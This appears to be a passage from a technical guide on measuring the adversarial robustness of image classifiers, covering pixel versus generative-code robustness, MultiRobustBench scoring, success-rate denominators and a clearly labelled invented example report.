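Buzhinsky and colleagues compared robustness to pixel changes with robustness to changes in a generative model's code. They used handwritten digits (MNIST), face photographs labelled male or female (CelebA), and scenes of bedrooms or churches (LSUN). For each dataset they trained five small classifiers: one for a single epoch, one normally, one with altered copies of the images, one with visible random noise, and one with both altered copies and noise.

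To measure conventional robustness, they searched for the shortest pixel change that altered the classifier's answer and averaged its length over 600 images. For the other measure, they searched for the shortest such change to the code. Because this attack otherwise tends to produce unusually long codes, they first shrank each code towards zero, which makes the picture more typical of its class. The table gives the results for faces. Both distances are L2 lengths divided by the square root of the number of values, and larger distances mean greater robustness.

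| Training | Clean accuracy | Pixel distance | Code distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One epoch | 95.0% | 0.0037 | 0.0757 |
| Normal | 97.5% | 0.0041 | 0.0907 |
| Altered copies | 96.5% | 0.0033 | 0.0845 |
| Random noise | 96.8% | 0.0143 | 0.0837 |
| Altered copies and noise | 94.7% | 0.0135 | 0.0739 |

Compared with normal training, training on noise made the shortest pixel change 3.5 times as long but the shortest code change 8% shorter. On the scenes, the shortest pixel change was 5.4 times as long and the shortest code change 12% shorter. Buzhinsky and colleagues found no positive association between robustness to pixel changes and robustness to code changes on either dataset. The shortest code change tended to be longer when accuracy on clean images was higher. On the digits, however, the two kinds of robustness were correlated.

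The code changes that fooled the noise-trained classifiers were no larger than those that fooled the others, but they altered the decoded picture more. A comparison at equal pixel distance would therefore favour these classifiers more than one at equal code distance.

The study used five classifiers per dataset, so one unusual model could affect the pattern considerably. Buzhinsky and colleagues warn that their search may miss shorter changes, which would make the classifiers seem more robust than they are and could rank them wrongly. The codes belong to separate generative models, so the study doesn't show how robust the classifiers' own hidden layers are.

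Perceptual distance raises the same problem, because two attacks can be equal in LPIPS but differ in pixel change, as the Latent Transfer Attack and its closest rival did. For every image, a tester can record the smallest pixel distance and the smallest LPIPS distance at which each attack succeeds. Plotting the success rate against each measure shows whether one attack is better at every distance. Because LPIPS has blind spots, people need to confirm any advantage that appears only in LPIPS.

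### Reporting the whole curve

Suppose classifier A keeps 80% accuracy at 2/255 and 30% at 8/255, while classifier B keeps 70% and 45% at the same budgets. Testing at only one budget would show a clear winner, but which classifier won would depend on the budget chosen.

*MultiRobustBench* shows how much a ranking can depend on the choice of attacks and on how a benchmark combines their results. It tests 16 CIFAR-10 models against nine kinds of attack, including pixel noise, colour shifts, spatial distortions and LPIPS-bounded changes, at 20 strengths each. For every attack and strength, the score is

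$$100\times\frac{\text{the model's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on that attack}}.$$

The score is a model's accuracy as a percentage of the specially trained network's accuracy, so a model with 30% accuracy scores 50 if that network gets 60%. This keeps the hardest attacks from dominating the average just because every model does badly against them.

A model's worst-case score is its lowest over all attacks and strengths. The best average score was 67.76, but the best worst-case score was 3.30. The three models with the best worst-case scores ranked fourth to sixth by average. One of them, trained with the LPIPS-bounded attack of Laidlaw and colleagues, had a worst-case score of 3.04. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues conclude that every model did worse than random guessing against its worst attack.

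These rankings combine all the attack strengths, so they don't show which model is best at each distance. The stability constant measures how sharply accuracy can change between attacks of nearly equal difficulty, and a lower value means steadier accuracy. Among four models trained on L2 perturbations, it ranged from 458 to 1,110. For a model with a high constant, a result at the training budget may be a poor guide to accuracy under slightly different attacks.

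To test many budgets quickly, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues use a binary search to find the smallest budget at which the attack fools the model on each image. This takes at most five runs for 20 budgets. The search assumes that if the model can be fooled on an image at one budget, it can also be fooled at every larger one. This is always true for a norm budget, because a larger budget permits the same perturbation.

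For an attack with a similarity penalty, each penalty weight λ gives one success rate and one typical distance. The tester should plot success rate against distance and label each point with its λ, since λ alone does not determine the distance. If the attack has separate budgets at the hidden layer and the input, the tester should plot a curve for each budget while holding the other constant.

### Labels and denominators

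People still need to look at the pictures, because a measure of plausibility can miss visible flaws. For faces, Buzhinsky and colleagues shrank the codes by about 11% and found visual artefacts in roughly half of the pictures made with the shortest code changes, even though these codes were more probable under the model's own distribution than the unperturbed ones. Shrinking the codes by 29% gave better pictures. For their measures, the researchers also take the correct label from the decoder, assuming that a decoder trained on men's faces always produces a man's face.

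A success rate also needs a stated denominator. Guo and colleagues define it as the share of adversarial examples that cause a misclassification, which leaves unclear whether images that the classifier already got wrong are included. The model of Kumari and colleagues has 87.80% accuracy on clean images and 49.12% under AutoAttack. It therefore misclassifies 50.9% of all images under attack, but the attack succeeds on only 44.1% of the images that the model originally got right.

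### A specimen report

**All results in this example are invented.** The tester uses 1,000 images that a classifier labels correctly and splits the network after its twelfth layer. The hidden-layer budget is the median L2 shift that PGD causes at that layer, and the input budget is 8/255 in the L∞ norm. An altered image counts as a failure only if at least three of five people still name its original class.

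| Measurement | Invented result | What one may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Free perturbation at the layer | 90% | The upper part fails close to most of these activations |
| Random perturbation of equal length at the layer | 3% | The direction of the change matters, not just its size |
| Unattacked image, saved and reloaded | 0% | Handling the files causes none of the failures |
| Matching input, run through the unmodified network | 35% | The whole network fails on at least 35% of these images within 8/255 |
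| Median distance left to the target, as a share of δ's length | 0.62 for successes, 0.88 for failures | Successful inputs reproduce more of δ, but far from all of it |
| Random pixel changes of equal size | 1% | Ordinary noise doesn't explain the 35% |
| AutoAttack at 8/255 | 44% | Matching is the weaker attack overall |
| Either attack at 8/255 | 47% | Robust accuracy on these images is at most 53% |
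| Matching input at 4/255 and 16/255 | 12% and 58% | The result depends strongly on the input budget |

Despite the fall from 90% to 35%, the other 55% of images may still be unsafe, and some inputs may still produce their perturbations. AutoAttack breaks a further 12% of the images within the same budget, so matching missed at least those. Doubling the budget lets matching succeed on another 23%, though some of these may be images that AutoAttack already broke at 8/255. The tester can't tell how much of the remaining gap comes from unrealisable perturbations and how much from a poor search.

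With 1,000 randomly chosen images, the sampling error on the 35% is about 3 percentage points either way. If users can only submit images, the 47% is the most informative figure, as a lower bound on how often the classifier can fail. The 90% describes a direct threat only if an attacker can edit the activations, for example because the weights are public.
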